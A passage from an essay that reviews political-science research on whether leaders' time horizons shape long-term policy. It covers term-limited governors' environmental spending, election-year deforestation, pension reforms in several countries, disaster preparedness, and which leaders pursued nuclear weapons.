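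In most states, governors spent more on the environment when they had the least time left in office. A short time horizon in office cannot explain that increase. It could explain why spending fell in green states, but the model explains both the increase and the fall.

Campaign money also seems an unlikely explanation. In the 1998 races for governor in the eight green states, environmental groups gave $26,856, while electric utilities gave $837,122 and the oil and gas industry gave $1,097,620. If governors had been working for donors, they would have had little reason to favor the environment while they could still run for reelection.

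The result for green states is less secure than the one for brown states. Four of the eight green states had no term limit, and California and Colorado adopted theirs only in 1990, so the estimate depends on a handful of governors in those two states and in Maine and Oregon. When List and Sturm also counted Delaware and New Jersey as green, the gap after close races roughly halved and was no longer statistically significant. The estimate for brown states uses 31 states with term limits, and the increase there grew to almost 20 percent when List and Sturm counted only the six states with the fewest members of environmental groups as brown.

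Ordinary voters may matter more than List and Sturm assume. In *How Democracy Matters*, Park (2016) argues that governors try to win over the voter in the middle rather than a committed minority. He measured voters' environmental preferences by how their members of Congress voted. Between 1995 and 2007, Republican governors of Democratic states spent more on the environment when the state's Democratic members had greener voting records. Park reports that spending rose by about 27 percent for each 1 percent increase in the Democrats' environmental voting score, but his equation uses logarithms on both sides, so the correct figure is about 0.27 percent. The pattern almost disappears when the data start in 1985. Since Park doesn't separate term-limited governors from the rest, his results cannot explain why the same state's spending changes when its governor can no longer run.

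If List and Sturm are right, term limits have no fixed effect on long-term policy, because they free leaders to follow their own views, which may or may not favor the future. A governor who supported flood defenses only to win votes may abandon them in a final term, while one who always wanted them may finally dare to pay for them. But spending on parks and wildlife is only a rough test, because much of it brings benefits within a year or two.

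### What governors want once they are free

Fredriksson, Wang and Mamun (2011), in *Are Politicians Office or Policy Motivated?*, tried to identify governors' private views. Using much of the same data, they compared Democratic and Republican governors after close elections. When governors could run again, environmental spending grew at no clearly different rate under the two parties. When governors were term-limited, it grew four to nine percentage points a year more slowly under Democrats than under Republicans.

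This gap is large compared with average growth, which was under 4 percent a year. If spending rose by 3 percent a year under one governor and fell by 3 percent a year under another, it would be 21 percent lower under the second after four years. The result held without the governors who later ran for Congress, who might still have been courting voters.

The direction is surprising because Democrats usually present themselves as the greener party. It may be partly due to the measure, which includes spending on fish and game that hunters and anglers value. The parties also may not have behaved alike while their governors could still run for re-election. Among governors who later reached a final term, spending before that term grew 9.7 points faster under the Democrats. The estimate is too imprecise to be statistically significant, but it does not rule out a difference.

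Companies also seem to respond to a governor's last term. In *Electoral Incentives and Firm Behavior*, Doyle, Di Maria and colleagues (2016) studied power plants between 1985 and 2005. Plants spent less on reducing water pollution under term-limited Democrats than under term-limited Republicans, but there was no clear gap when governors could run again. States also carried out fewer inspections under term-limited Democrats, and plants' spending on pollution control rose roughly in proportion to the number of inspections. Most of the spending gap came from higher spending under term-limited Republicans, and the evidence for lower spending under term-limited Democrats is weaker.

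Doyle and colleagues reason that if plants were investing with later inspections in mind, the governor's party should matter most when the governor might stay in office. The party mattered only when the governor was certain to leave, so the plants seem to have been responding to the current inspectors.

Both studies use close elections, but here a close result doesn't effectively randomize which places have a term-limited Democrat and which have a term-limited Republican. In a state with a two-term limit, a governor becomes term-limited by winning re-election. If a Democratic governor narrowly loses, the Republican who takes over is new and can run again, so is not part of the comparison. The studies therefore mostly compare places that narrowly re-elected a Democrat with places that narrowly re-elected a Republican. Doyle and colleagues list nine states where a term-limited Democrat had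 won by 1 percent or less and nine where a term-limited Republican had. Only Mississippi and North Carolina are on both lists.

Both groups of researchers adjust for lasting differences between states or plants in some of their analyses, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Doyle and colleagues also mention a conflicting result on the parties from Beland and Boucher (2015), who found less air pollution under Democratic governors. The evidence that governors change course in their last term is therefore better than the evidence on which party's governors are greener.

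### Freer politicians or better ones

Term-limited politicians also differ from newcomers because voters have already re-elected them. *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?* (Fouirnaies and Hall, 2018) uses a simple model to explain how this difference can mislead researchers.

Suppose half of all politicians are competent. Competent politicians work hard in their first term to win re-election, and they always get good results. In their last term they stop trying and get good results 70 percent of the time. Incompetent politicians never get good results, and voters remove them after one term. First-term politicians then succeed 50 percent of the time and last-term politicians 70 percent. A researcher who compares the two groups will conclude that removing the next election improves performance by 20 points, although it lowers each competent politician's success rate by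 30 points.

Fouirnaies and Hall compared the same legislators before and after their last election. They studied roughly 6,000 members of American state legislatures that allow at least three terms, using about 780,000 bills and 16 million individual votes. In their last term, legislators sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes. The decline was largest among those who never ran for office again.

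Less effort hurts long-term policy when that policy requires drafting a complicated law and getting it through committee. Legislators also did not become more careful with money in their last term. In four states that estimate what bills will cost, their last-term proposals were, if anything, worse for the budget. This is limited evidence, from only four states, against the theory that elections cause overspending.

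Legislators' ideological positions, measured from their votes, did not change in their last term. This seems to contradict the idea that term-limited politicians start to follow their own views, but a score based on every vote could miss a change on a single issue, and List and Sturm expect pandering mainly on issues that most voters ignore. A single legislator also rarely decides whether a bill passes, so legislators have less to gain from changing sides.

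List and Sturm don't compare the same governor in different terms, so selection could affect their results too. In their model, however, selection would push spending in the opposite direction from what they found. Green states re-elect sincerely green governors more often, so term-limited governors there should be greener than newcomers, yet they spent less. Experience and competence might help a governor find more money for parks, which could explain some of the increase in brown states but not the fall in green ones.

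### Forests before elections

Term limits mainly affect the direction of policy, while the electoral calendar can also affect its timing. Sanford (2018), in *Democratization, Elections, and Public Goods*, argues that close elections encourage deforestation. Clearing forest gives a few people timber and fields immediately, and they know which politician to credit, whereas the benefits of a standing forest, such as cleaner water and fewer floods, come slowly and are spread across many people. Allowing the clearing also takes nothing from the government's budget, so a leader who is afraid of losing has reason to give people forest to clear.

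Kenya's president, Daniel arap Moi, did this before the country's first competitive election in 1992. In Sanford's account of the Mau Forest Reserve, which spans three counties, farms have replaced most of the forest in Nakuru, where elections were close. Most of the forest still stands in Narok, which reliably voted for the opposition, and in Bomet, which reliably voted for the ruling party.

Sanford tested whether this happens elsewhere by dividing the land of 148 countries into squares about 55 kilometers across and tracking the forest in them through 523 national elections between 1975 and 2005. Forest loss was about 10 percent higher in election years than in other years, and up to 30 percent higher when the election was close. Forest loss rose by about 20 percent for every ten-point fall in the winner's margin.

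The published version of *Democratization, Elections, and Public Goods* gives much larger figures than the earlier version. Countries lost over one percentage point more of their forest cover in a year with a close election than in a year without one, and each ten-point fall in the margin added 0.7 percentage points. These increases are roughly five to ten times the average global rate of forest loss. Because the estimate grew so much between versions, its direction is more believable than its size.

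The number of squares also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because all the squares in a country share the same national elections. Böhmelt and Bernauer (2025), in *New evidence reveals curvilinear relationship between levels of democracy and deforestation*, point out that Sanford's results are weaker when each country counts as one observation per year. In their own analysis, partial democracies lose the most forest and full democracies the least. They suggest that leaders of partial democracies have to win elections but face weaker courts and legislatures, which makes it easier to hand out logging rights. That may be why Moi, unlike a Swedish prime minister, could give away protected forest.

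Elections do not always increase deforestation. Mongabay's *Do elections spur deforestation?* (2023) describes a multi-country study in which deforestation was lower in years with uncompetitive elections than in years without elections. It was higher in years with competitive elections than in years with uncompetitive ones, which fits Sanford's argument. But in Brazil, Pailler (2018) found that deforestation rose by 8 to 10 percent in municipal election years when the mayor ran for reelection.

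Election timing matters more for forests than for most policies because even a brief rise in clearing does lasting damage. An old forest cleared to win an election won't grow back by the next one, whereas bringing forward a road to open before an election changes only when the road is built.

### Climate policy as elections approach

Governments seem to favor different kinds of climate policy before elections. Schulze (2021), in *Policy Characteristics, Electoral Cycles, and the Partisan Politics of Climate Change*, studied 29 democracies from 1990 to 2016 and found that governments tended to adopt more climate policies as an election approached. The increase came from "soft" policies such as subsidies, research grants and public information. Governments adopted "hard" policies, such as taxes and regulations, at a fairly steady rate throughout the term.

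This only partly fits Nordhaus's theory that governments impose costs early in their terms and hand out benefits late. Governments did hand out benefits before elections, but they did not hold back taxes and regulations until just afterward. Left-wing governments even adopted hard policies more often than other governments did, especially before elections. But governments can adopt taxes often and keep them low, so they may still have been avoiding the most painful ones.

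Fuel prices show more sign of electoral pressure, perhaps because drivers notice them every week. *Pain at the Pump, Pain at the Polls?* (Fails 2025) examined monthly gasoline prices in more than 90 democracies between 1990 and 2015. It found that an approaching election lowered prices where the government was unsure of winning and the state had little administrative capacity. Fails's explanation is that stronger states can help households through social programs instead.

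Electoral competition may also affect long-run fuel tax levels. *Changing prices in a changing climate* finds that gasoline taxes in high-income democracies between 1988 and 2013 were lower where electoral competition was stronger. The suggested reason is that secure governments can impose costs now for a stable climate later. As with European cabinets, though, the cause could be either that secure governments expect to stay in office longer or that they have less need for votes.

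Voting systems can change how much electoral pressure leaders feel. *Institutions and Climate Change*, a research review by Campos, Ginefra and colleagues (2026), describes a study by Finnegan and colleagues of fuel taxes after the oil price shocks of the 1970s. Countries kept their fuel taxes high if they had both a strong welfare state and proportional representation, in which parties win seats roughly in line with their share of the vote. Countries with majoritarian elections cut theirs by 20 to 40 percent in real terms over the following decade. Every country faced the same jump in oil prices, so this is better evidence than most comparisons between countries. But countries with proportional systems kept their taxes high only where trade unions supported climate policy or stayed neutral.

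Campos and colleagues also discuss Lockwood's comparison of renewable energy subsidies in Germany and Britain. Germany kept subsidies that cost consumers about €7 billion a year, while Britain reversed its own when they cost around £1 billion, after critical press coverage and a revolt by members of the governing party. In Germany, several coalition parties shared the blame, and the government could negotiate exemptions for industries that used a lot of energy. Leaders in both countries faced regular elections, so the electoral calendar alone cannot explain why only Britain reversed its subsidies.

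### Longer terms

Lengthening a leader's term delays the next election but does not remove it. Between 1941 and 1992, 21 American states extended their governors' terms from two years to four. *Fiscal Policy and Politicians' Term Length* (Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin, 2025) compares these states with others that still had two-year terms, over the ten years before and after each change.

Longer terms reduced both state spending and revenue by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of GDP, with residents' personal income standing in for GDP. The upper figure is about 7 percent of what the states had been spending. That is far more than any change List and Sturm found, since even a fifth of environmental spending is less than 0.4 percent of a state's total spending. Deficits barely changed, because spending and revenue fell by similar amounts.

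The savings under four-year terms came in the years between elections. In election years, governors with two-year and four-year terms had similar budgets. In the first year of a four-year term, spending was about 0.6 percentage points of GDP lower than in the first year of a two-year term, when the next election was only a year away. States with four-year terms were also more likely to shrink their budgets during economic booms, when it is easiest to prepare for a recession.

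Spending fell mainly under governors who could run again. It fell more in states with close elections and in those where more households had owned a radio in 1930, which Cipullo and colleagues use as a sign of how well informed voters were. This suggests that electoral incentives mattered more than the extra time. If time alone reduced spending, it should also have fallen under governors who could not run again, since they too had four years instead of two. Longer terms also attracted candidates with more education and political experience, who may have governed differently.

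The longer terms may not have caused the whole reduction. Many states lengthened terms after commissions on efficient government recommended it, and those states may also have been trying to save money in other ways. Cipullo and colleagues adjusted for several other reforms, including balanced-budget rules, and the estimates remained similar. But when they adjusted for everything at once, the fall in revenue was no longer statistically significant.

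Most of the savings came from current spending, which pays for day-to-day services, rather than capital spending on things like roads and buildings. Cipullo and colleagues think this fits the idea that governors with longer terms prioritize far-sighted investment. But a state that spends less on services and builds the same number of roads isn't investing any more than before. Some current spending, such as teachers' salaries or the wages of disease laboratory staff, also has long-term benefits.

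## Pensions and disaster preparedness: who accepts costs now for gains later

Pensions make the choice between present and future unusually clear because actuaries forecast a scheme's costs decades ahead. Under pay-as-you-go financing, this year's contributions pay for this year's pensions. Under advance funding, the government collects more than it needs now and invests the surplus to help pay for later pensions.

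Suppose a pension is 40 percent of the average wage and there are four workers for each pensioner. Pay-as-you-go contributions are then 10 percent of wages. If the number of pensioners doubles in thirty years while the workforce and wages stay the same, contributions will have to rise to 20 percent. A government could instead raise them to about 15.5 percent now and keep them there permanently, provided the invested surplus earns 2 percent a year after inflation.

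Most of the people who would gain if workers paid more now cannot vote yet. A 55-year-old would pay an extra 5.5 percent of wages until retirement and receive the same pension. Even someone who starts work today and retires in forty years would pay the extra 5.5 points for thirty years, then pay 4.5 points less for only ten. Today's workers would gain only if the government would otherwise have cut their pensions.

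### Who pays when nobody else can be made to

In *Governing for the Long Term*, a study of pension policy in four countries, Jacobs (2011) describes three obstacles to policies that impose costs now for gains later. Voters may punish the immediate cost, nobody can be sure how a policy will turn out decades later, and organized groups would rather have someone else pay. Boston (2014), in *Governing for the Future*, restates these obstacles as conditions for success. Governments are most likely to invest when they are fairly safe from defeat, when political elites agree that the policy will pay off, and when powerful groups find investment attractive compared with their other options.

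The condition about organized groups is the most original. In an earlier article, *The Politics of When*, Jacobs (2008) points out that employers' federations and trade unions look further ahead than most voters, because the next election is an arbitrary date to them. But an employers' federation worried about rising contributions can press for lower pensions in thirty years, which costs its members nothing now. It has reason to accept higher contributions today only if the people who would lose from those cuts can block them. Jacobs therefore expects investment to be easier when many people can veto reforms, as long as politicians also have some protection from angry voters, whereas political scientists usually expect vetoes to make painful reforms harder.

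In 1985, Margaret Thatcher's government proposed phasing out Britain's earnings-related state pension and making everyone save through an employer's scheme or a personal account. This would have been expensive at first, because people would have had to build up new savings while the state kept paying pensions already earned. Firms with their own pension schemes would immediately have paid an extra 3 percentage points in payroll tax. By 2033, the state would have saved £26 billion a year.

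Employers objected to the original plan even though they stood to gain from it in the long run, since the contributions they shared with workers were otherwise due to rise from 2 percent of earnings in 1991 to 10.6 percent in 2033. They objected because they had a cheaper option. A cabinet with a large, disciplined majority could promise smaller pensions to future retirees, and unions and welfare groups could not stop it. The 1986 law made these cuts, which took full effect only in 2010, and made personal accounts voluntary. Ministers expected the law to cost £750 million over five years, compared with £1 billion in the first year alone under the original plan.

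Power was much more widely spread in the United States when Social Security, the national pension program, ran short of money in 1977. President Jimmy Carter wanted employers, higher earners and general tax revenue to fill the gap, while business groups wanted gradual benefit cuts. Each side had enough allies in Congress to block the other, and neither could accept letting the program fail. They settled on a sharp rise in payroll taxes, which was nobody's first choice and was then the largest peacetime tax increase in American history. A second crisis, in 1983, ended similarly, with immediate tax increases and benefit cuts worth over half a percent of GDP.

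The emergencies helped politicians justify these costs, and might explain the American reforms better than the division of power does. Jacobs therefore also examines Canada, whose pension plan was in no immediate danger in the 1990s. Actuaries forecast that contributions would have to rise from 5.6 to 14.2 percent of earnings by 2030. Ontario's government wanted lower benefits, Quebec's wanted higher contributions, and either could effectively veto a reform. In 1998, they and the federal government agreed to raise contributions to 9.9 percent within six years and to trim benefits modestly.

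The table compares the leaders' own horizons with what their countries did.

| Reform | Leader and age | Hold on office | Who could block a deal | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1977 | Carter, 53 | Uncertain | Factions and committees in Congress | Large tax increase from 1979 |
| United States, 1983 | Reagan, 72 | Uncertain | Each party, through Congress | Immediate tax increases and benefit cuts |
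| Britain, 1986 | Thatcher, 60 | Strong | Few people outside the governing party | Smaller pensions for later retirees |
| Canada, 1998 | Chrétien, 64 | Fairly strong | Ontario and Quebec | Contributions nearly doubled in six years |

Neither age nor security in office predicts which leaders invested. Carter and Reagan accepted similar bargains at ages almost twenty years apart, and Thatcher, who had the firmest hold on power, imposed the smallest immediate cost. But she had wanted to impose a larger one, so her security may have influenced what she proposed even if it did not decide what passed.

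Four reforms are too few to rule out a moderate effect of leaders' horizons. The institutional argument is also hard to disprove when power is widely spread, because it predicts investment if politicians have enough protection from voters and deadlock if they don't. The 1983 reform was supposed to keep Social Security solvent until 2060. Official projections now show its retirement fund running out in the early 2030s, and Congress has not agreed on a comparable reform. Critics also argue that the program's surpluses made it easier for the government to borrow for other purposes, in which case the program saved less than it appeared to.

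Uncertainty matters most in Jacobs's account of Germany's reforms of 1989 and 2001. Germany's history gives a good reason to be cautious about pension funds. The German officials who designed the world's first public pension scheme in 1889 modeled it on commercial insurance, and the surviving records don't show them discussing whether later governments might misuse its fund. Political misuse wiped out the fund within thirty years.

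### Recessions and the timing of reform

In *What drives pension reforms in the OECD?*, Beetsma, Klaassen and colleagues (2020) tested whether governments act when forecasts of aging get worse, as they should if they plan pensions far ahead. Using a record of pension measures from 1970 to 2017, they found that governments were more likely to cut pensions, and less likely to expand them, when the economy weakened. Aging across the OECD as a whole explained the general trend toward reform, but a country's own demographic changes did not explain when it acted.

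Romp and Beetsma (2023), in *OECD Pension reform*, used the same record for 23 countries and again found that reforms coincided with economic shocks, not current or projected demographic ones. *Drivers of pension reform measures in the OECD* (VOX, 2017), an earlier summary of the research, reported that political change did not drive the timing either. Many reforms with long-term benefits may therefore have begun as attempts to fix the current budget. A recession may also make voters more willing to accept bad news, as the American crises did.

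These studies do not test personal horizons directly, because they did not measure how long each leader expected to live or govern. But a leader with a long horizon would have little reason to wait for a recession before dealing with a problem that actuaries had forecast years earlier. Fear of defeat may also explain less of the delay than politicians suppose, since there is no robust evidence that governments generally lose elections because they passed a major pension reform.

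Large pension redesigns can take longer than most governments last. The new Dutch pension law followed at least twelve years of negotiations between unions, employers, the government and parliament (Romp, 2024). Other countries that completed a redesign usually did so after a similarly long political process, as in Germany and Sweden, or under outside pressure, as in Greece. Mark Rutte was Dutch prime minister throughout those twelve years, so the case is compatible with a long office horizon. But he led several coalitions and could not have imposed the new system alone.

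American states can promise public employees pensions now and leave later governors to find the money. Public employees follow their pensions closely, while other taxpayers rarely notice whether the fund is getting enough. Where the two parties are evenly matched, both may therefore offer generous pensions and avoid the taxes needed to fund them. But close competition also shortens each party's expected time in office, so this pattern would not show whether parties underfund pensions to win votes or because they expect to leave office soon. The larger deficits of European cabinets nearing an election are ambiguous in the same way.

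Budget rules can make matters worse. When money has been short, states with balanced-budget requirements have tended to pay too little into their pension funds and to choose discount rates that make the shortfall look smaller. A promise to pay $100 in twenty years appears as a debt of about $46 today at a discount rate of 4 percent but about $21 at 8 percent, even though the state owes the same pension.

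### France raises its pension age, then stops

Emmanuel Macron raised France's minimum pension age from 62 to 64 in 2023, when the constitution barred him from standing for a third consecutive term. The age was to rise by three months a year. His allies had lost their parliamentary majority the year before, so the government used a constitutional procedure that passes a bill without a vote unless parliament votes the government out. A no-confidence motion failed by nine votes.

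Macron's earlier conduct partly supports the idea that leaders in their last term can act without needing voters' support. In early 2020, when he could still run again, his government withdrew a plan to make people work until 64 for a full pension after weeks of strikes. In 2023, it went ahead with raising the pension age despite huge protests. But Macron had campaigned for re-election in 2022 on raising the age to 65, so he was willing to defend an unpopular reform while he still needed votes.

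The reversal came while he was still president. After an early election in 2024 left him with fewer allies in parliament, opposition parties brought down two prime ministers in less than a year. A third, Sébastien Lecornu, offered in October 2025 to suspend the reform, and most Socialist deputies then did not vote to remove him. Parliament passed the suspension that December. The law holds the minimum retirement age at 62 years and nine months until January 2028, leaving the next increase until after the presidential election due in spring 2027.

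In both 2023 and 2025, Macron was in his forties and could not run again, so neither his age nor his term limit explains the change. The balance of power in parliament explains it much better. A short horizon did matter in one respect, since Lecornu could have lost his job within days, but his immediate problem was finding votes in parliament.

France also had less of an investment to protect than the United States or Canada. The reform mostly required people approaching retirement to work longer, while affecting existing pensioners little, so much of the reform shifted costs from one group to another. The unions had not agreed to it. The American and Canadian compromises took more bargaining, but they gave both sides a reason to leave them in place.

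### Votes for relief but not for preparation

Disaster preparedness has a much higher return than most pension reforms, yet American governments have spent little on it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared government spending and disaster damage with American election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, even though each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage. According to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), preparedness received only 3 percent of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010, and relief received the rest.

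A short office horizon can hardly explain this by itself. Suppose the whole $15 arrives in ten years, and a leader cares only about benefits that arrive while they are in office. Using the discount factor of 0.97 from the laboratory example, a leader with a 75 percent chance of staying in office each year values the $15 at about 62 cents, and one with a 95 percent chance values it at about $6.60. The less secure leader would refuse to spend the dollar, but giving benefits that arrive after they leave office even 4 percent of their full weight would change the decision.

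Politicians give up more than the dollar, however, because they could have spent it on relief that wins votes. The $15 is an average estimated from past spending, not from an experiment, and a much larger program would eventually run out of such good projects. A return a third as large would still be attractive.

Jacobs's theory also fits this case poorly. He suggests that governments may be more likely to invest in protection against natural disasters because they can't easily shift physical damage from one group to another. But federal relief shifts much of the financial loss from a flooded town to taxpayers across the country. A mayor who expects Washington to pay for rebuilding has less reason to ask local voters to pay for a levee.

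Voters may also care more about preparedness than election results suggest. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who argue that legislators could win support by funding preparedness but typically assume that the public prefers relief. People can tell a researcher they approve of a flood barrier but not think of it when they vote, particularly if the barrier works and no flood occurs. If legislators have misread their voters, giving them more accurate information about public opinion might improve preparedness more than lengthening their terms would.

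### Impatience or distrust

People who reject a long-term policy may be impatient, or they may doubt that the promised benefit will ever come. If voters think a pension promise has a 95 percent chance of surviving each year, it has only about a 21 percent chance, by their estimate, of surviving for thirty years. Even voters who care as much about life in thirty years as about life today would be reluctant to pay much for it.

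Jacobs and Scott Matthews tested the two explanations in a survey experiment on Americans, published in 2012. They described a Social Security reform and varied how long its benefits would take to arrive. Longer delays reduced support, which the researchers attributed mainly to doubt that the benefits would arrive, not to impatience. Respondents didn't have to pay the higher tax, so the experiment may understate how much the immediate cost matters to people. The German pension fund and the French suspension suggest that such doubts are often reasonable.

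Experience of disasters does not seem to make people much more willing to prepare for them. The study that Route Fifty describes found that people who opposed preparedness spending had enough experience of disasters, but did not know about or misunderstood the advantages of preparedness over relief. Distrust is a different problem, since a voter may trust the government completely and still not know that a levee costs less than rebuilding a town.

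A leader with a long horizon can explain the benefits or try to protect a fund from later governments, but so can a leader without one. Carter and Reagan accepted large immediate costs with no assurance of re-election, because the alternatives were worse for groups whose support they needed. The strongest evidence in these examples that leaders' own horizons matter is that Thatcher and Macron proposed costly reforms when they had less to fear from voters. British employers and French opposition parties then decided how much of those reforms survived.

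## Nuclear policy and war: time horizon or life experience

Nuclear weapons are the closest well-studied example of a dangerous technology that leaders personally make decisions about. Nuclear programs are secret and few people have a say in them, even in democracies, whereas a prime minister who wants to reform pensions has to win over a parliament. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013), in *When Leaders Matter*, say they know of no country that made a sustained effort to build the bomb without its leader's backing. If leaders' time horizons affect any policy, they should affect nuclear policy.

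A long time horizon could make a leader either more or less likely to seek nuclear weapons. A government that wants the bomb pays for reactors and scientists early and risks sanctions or an attack on its facilities, while the protection comes years later. On the simplest horizon argument, leaders who expect to stay in office should therefore be keener on the bomb, though most people would not call that far-sighted government. A leader who looks even further ahead might refuse to build it, for fear that neighboring states would then build their own.

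The bomb also differs from a laboratory because it may keep the leader in power. Suppose office is worth 10 a year, the discount factor is 0.97 as before, and the weapons take ten years to build. A program that then raises a secure leader's yearly chance of staying in office from 95 to 97 percent is worth about 18 to that leader today. One that raises an insecure leader's chance from 75 to 95 percent is worth less than 4, because that leader has only a 6 percent chance of still being in office when the weapons are ready.

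### Former rebels and the bomb

Fuhrmann and Horowitz studied leaders' past experience rather than their time horizons. They asked whether having once tried to overthrow a government affected whether a leader tried to build nuclear weapons. Of the 1,322 leaders in their study, who held office between 1945 and 2000, 41 leaders in 16 countries tried to build them. They define rebels broadly, including Mao, who fought a guerrilla war, and the organizers of coups, but also Nehru, who campaigned nonviolently against British rule, and de Gaulle, who fought the German occupation.

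By this definition, former rebels account for about 36 percent of the leaders' years in office in the data. In the 1980s, former rebels were pursuing the bomb in 8.42 percent of their years in office, compared with 2.15 percent for other leaders. Over the whole period, 29 of the 41 leaders who pursued it were former rebels. Of the countries that tried to build the bomb, only Britain and the United States never had a former rebel in power while doing so.

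Fuhrmann and Horowitz give two reasons for this. People who have fought for independence or tried to overthrow a government know how fragile power is and don't like to depend on an ally for defense. They are also unusually willing to take risks, partly because cautious people seldom join revolts and partly because those who end up governing have usually seen their gambles succeed. De Gaulle is a good example of the first reason. He feared the Soviet Union more than the United States, but he took France out of NATO's military command and insisted that France needed its own bomb.

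Some evidence supports the idea that former rebels distrust allies. Leaders without a rebel past were less likely to pursue the bomb if their country had a nuclear-armed ally, but such an alliance made no clear difference for former rebels. Still, Fuhrmann and Horowitz say they can't tell which of the two reasons matters more.

Neither reason depends on how long a leader expects to rule. Former rebels know how easily governments fall, which should, if anything, shorten their office horizon. A shorter horizon would make the ten-year weapons program in the example above less attractive, unless the leader expected the main danger to come from foreign enemies.

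### Whether the countries explain it

Former rebels often come to power in countries that have been through a civil war or an occupation, and any leader of such a country might want a deterrent. Fuhrmann and Horowitz therefore adjusted for recent civil war, the number of neighboring countries, the political system and whether the leader took power irregularly, for instance in a coup. They also adjusted for alliances, wealth, trade, civilian nuclear cooperation and membership in the Nonproliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

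After these adjustments, they estimate that a former rebel had nearly a 25 percent chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year, compared with about 4 percent for another leader in the same circumstances. Both figures are much higher than is typical because they are for a leader who has not yet spent any time in office without a program. The ratio between them, 6.4, is more informative.

The effect held when they compared leaders of the same country, although this comparison uses only 621 of the 6,949 observations because countries that never sought the bomb drop out. It also held when they matched former rebels with other leaders in similar countries, and when they kept only leaders who had come to power by regular means. But a country's circumstances can still change just before a rebel takes over. For example, an invasion may produce both a resistance hero and a lasting wish for a deterrent.

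Counting every year of a leader's rule also exaggerates how much evidence there is. When Fuhrmann and Horowitz counted each leader once, a rebel past multiplied the odds of pursuing the bomb by about 4, half as much as in their main analysis, with a margin of error from about 1.2 to 15. Even leaders are not wholly separate cases, because many inherited a program. France and Yugoslavia account for seven leaders each, all former rebels, and most of them governed for about a year. But the finding does not depend on these two countries, and it also holds when the analysis covers only decisions to start a program.

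### Where tenure and age come in

This research measures tenure only as time already served. The longer leaders had governed without a weapons program, the less likely they were to start one. Pierre Mendès France and Iran's Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani began programs the year they took office, and Muammar Qaddafi began Libya's the year after he seized power.

This could be an effect of the office horizon, since new leaders often have the most time in office ahead of them. Fuhrmann and Horowitz suggest instead that institutions constrain leaders more as time passes, so their personal history matters less. Another explanation is that leaders who want nuclear weapons tend to start early, so most of those who have gone ten years without a program never wanted one.

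The analysis that counted each leader once adjusted for total time in office, and each extra year was associated with about 8 percent higher odds of having pursued nuclear weapons. But leaders who govern longer have more chances to start a program, and the total includes years they may not have expected to get.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz do not include the leader's age in any of the article's models or in the additional checks they describe. The leaders who started programs ranged from Qaddafi, in his late twenties, to Israel's David Ben-Gurion, in his late sixties. That range is not very informative unless these leaders are compared with those who did not start one. *Who Pursues the Bomb?* (Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues, 2024) still lists age among the traits whose effect on weapons of mass destruction researchers have not yet examined systematically.

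No published study appears to isolate the effect of a leader's time horizon, whether measured in remaining years of life or in office, on nuclear policy. This would be difficult because few of the 41 leaders faced a term limit, and a model estimating their risk of removal would rely on wars and coups, which also affect how much a country wants a deterrent.

### Dictators who rule alone

Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, found that personalist regimes were substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than any other kind of regime. In a personalist regime, one person controls the whole state, and neither the army nor the ruling party is strong enough to refuse an order. For years, most researchers had agreed that democracies and dictatorships were about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks argue that researchers reached this conclusion because they had put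 very different dictatorships in one category.

Way and Weeks attribute this partly to motive, since a bomb can protect an unpopular ruler from foreign intervention even if nobody threatens the country itself. They write that North Korea sped up its program after watching the fall of Saddam Hussein. They also argue that nobody can stop such a ruler. A weapons program diverts money for years and may bring sanctions, so most leaders need lasting agreement from their supporters, but a personalist dictator can ignore objections or remove the people who raise them.

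This is the closest that research on nuclear weapons comes to studying the office horizon, but the logic differs from Olson's. His secure ruler builds roads because he already expects to stay in power, whereas a personalist dictator builds the bomb to keep himself there. Comparing regime types can't show whether that motive matters more than the lack of constraints, because the two usually occur together.

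Many personalist rulers are also former rebels, so an apparent effect of one trait could be due to the other. When Fuhrmann and Horowitz included both in one analysis, a rebel past still multiplied the odds of pursuing nuclear weapons by about 7. Personalist rule nearly tripled the odds, but that estimate was only borderline statistically significant.

### Schooling, poverty and childhood wars

The political scientist Ellen Park looked further back in leaders' lives in *Is the Pursuit of Nukes Driven by Leaders or Systems?* (2023), which examined about 1,400 leaders in office between 1945 and 2000. Those who had grown up poor, served in the military, spent time abroad or studied something other than economics were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. She treats all of these as signs that a person tolerates risk. She argues that economists learn to weigh costs against benefits and become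 more cautious.

Her main example is Park Chung-hee, who governed South Korea in the 1960s and 1970s and was the only South Korean president to pursue the bomb. The usual explanation is that he feared North Korea and doubted that American troops would stay. Ellen Park points out that other presidents also faced northern attacks and American troop withdrawals. Park Chung-hee had been poor as a child, trained as a soldier and lived abroad. But he had also led a coup, so he counts as a former rebel for Fuhrmann and Horowitz, and one case can't show which part of his past led him to pursue the bomb.

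Ellen Park's dissertation, *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, uses an index of risk tolerance that combines age with class, education and military service, so the index can't isolate the effect of age. Even a separate estimate wouldn't show whether time horizons matter, because young leaders might seek nuclear weapons out of boldness or because they expect to live long enough to benefit from them.

Where leaders studied may also matter. Matsuura and colleagues found that leaders who had studied in Western countries were generally less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, but those who had studied in Western countries with nuclear weapons were more likely to. Both groups were less likely to pursue chemical or biological weapons. They suggest that students in countries like Britain see the status that nuclear weapons bring but also absorb a strong taboo against poison gas.

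General ability or ambition can't easily explain that contrast, because either should affect all these programs in the same direction. But students don't choose countries at random. Political families in India and Pakistan often sent their children to Britain, and both countries had their own reasons to want the bomb, so a few South Asian leaders could account for much of the result.

Kim (2023) argues that people who lived through wartime violence as children become more supportive of nuclear weapons, as protection against invasion, but more reluctant to use military force. This would be a cohort effect, although in data from a single year it could look like an effect of age.

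These studies support the explanation based on beliefs and experience better than the one based on time horizons, but only the first explanation has been fairly tested. Also, with 41 leaders and dozens of biographical facts to try, some facts will match the leaders' decisions by chance. Ellen Park suggests using leaders' profiles to anticipate policy on autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence too, which would at least test the profiles on decisions that nobody has used to choose the traits.

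### Older leaders and war

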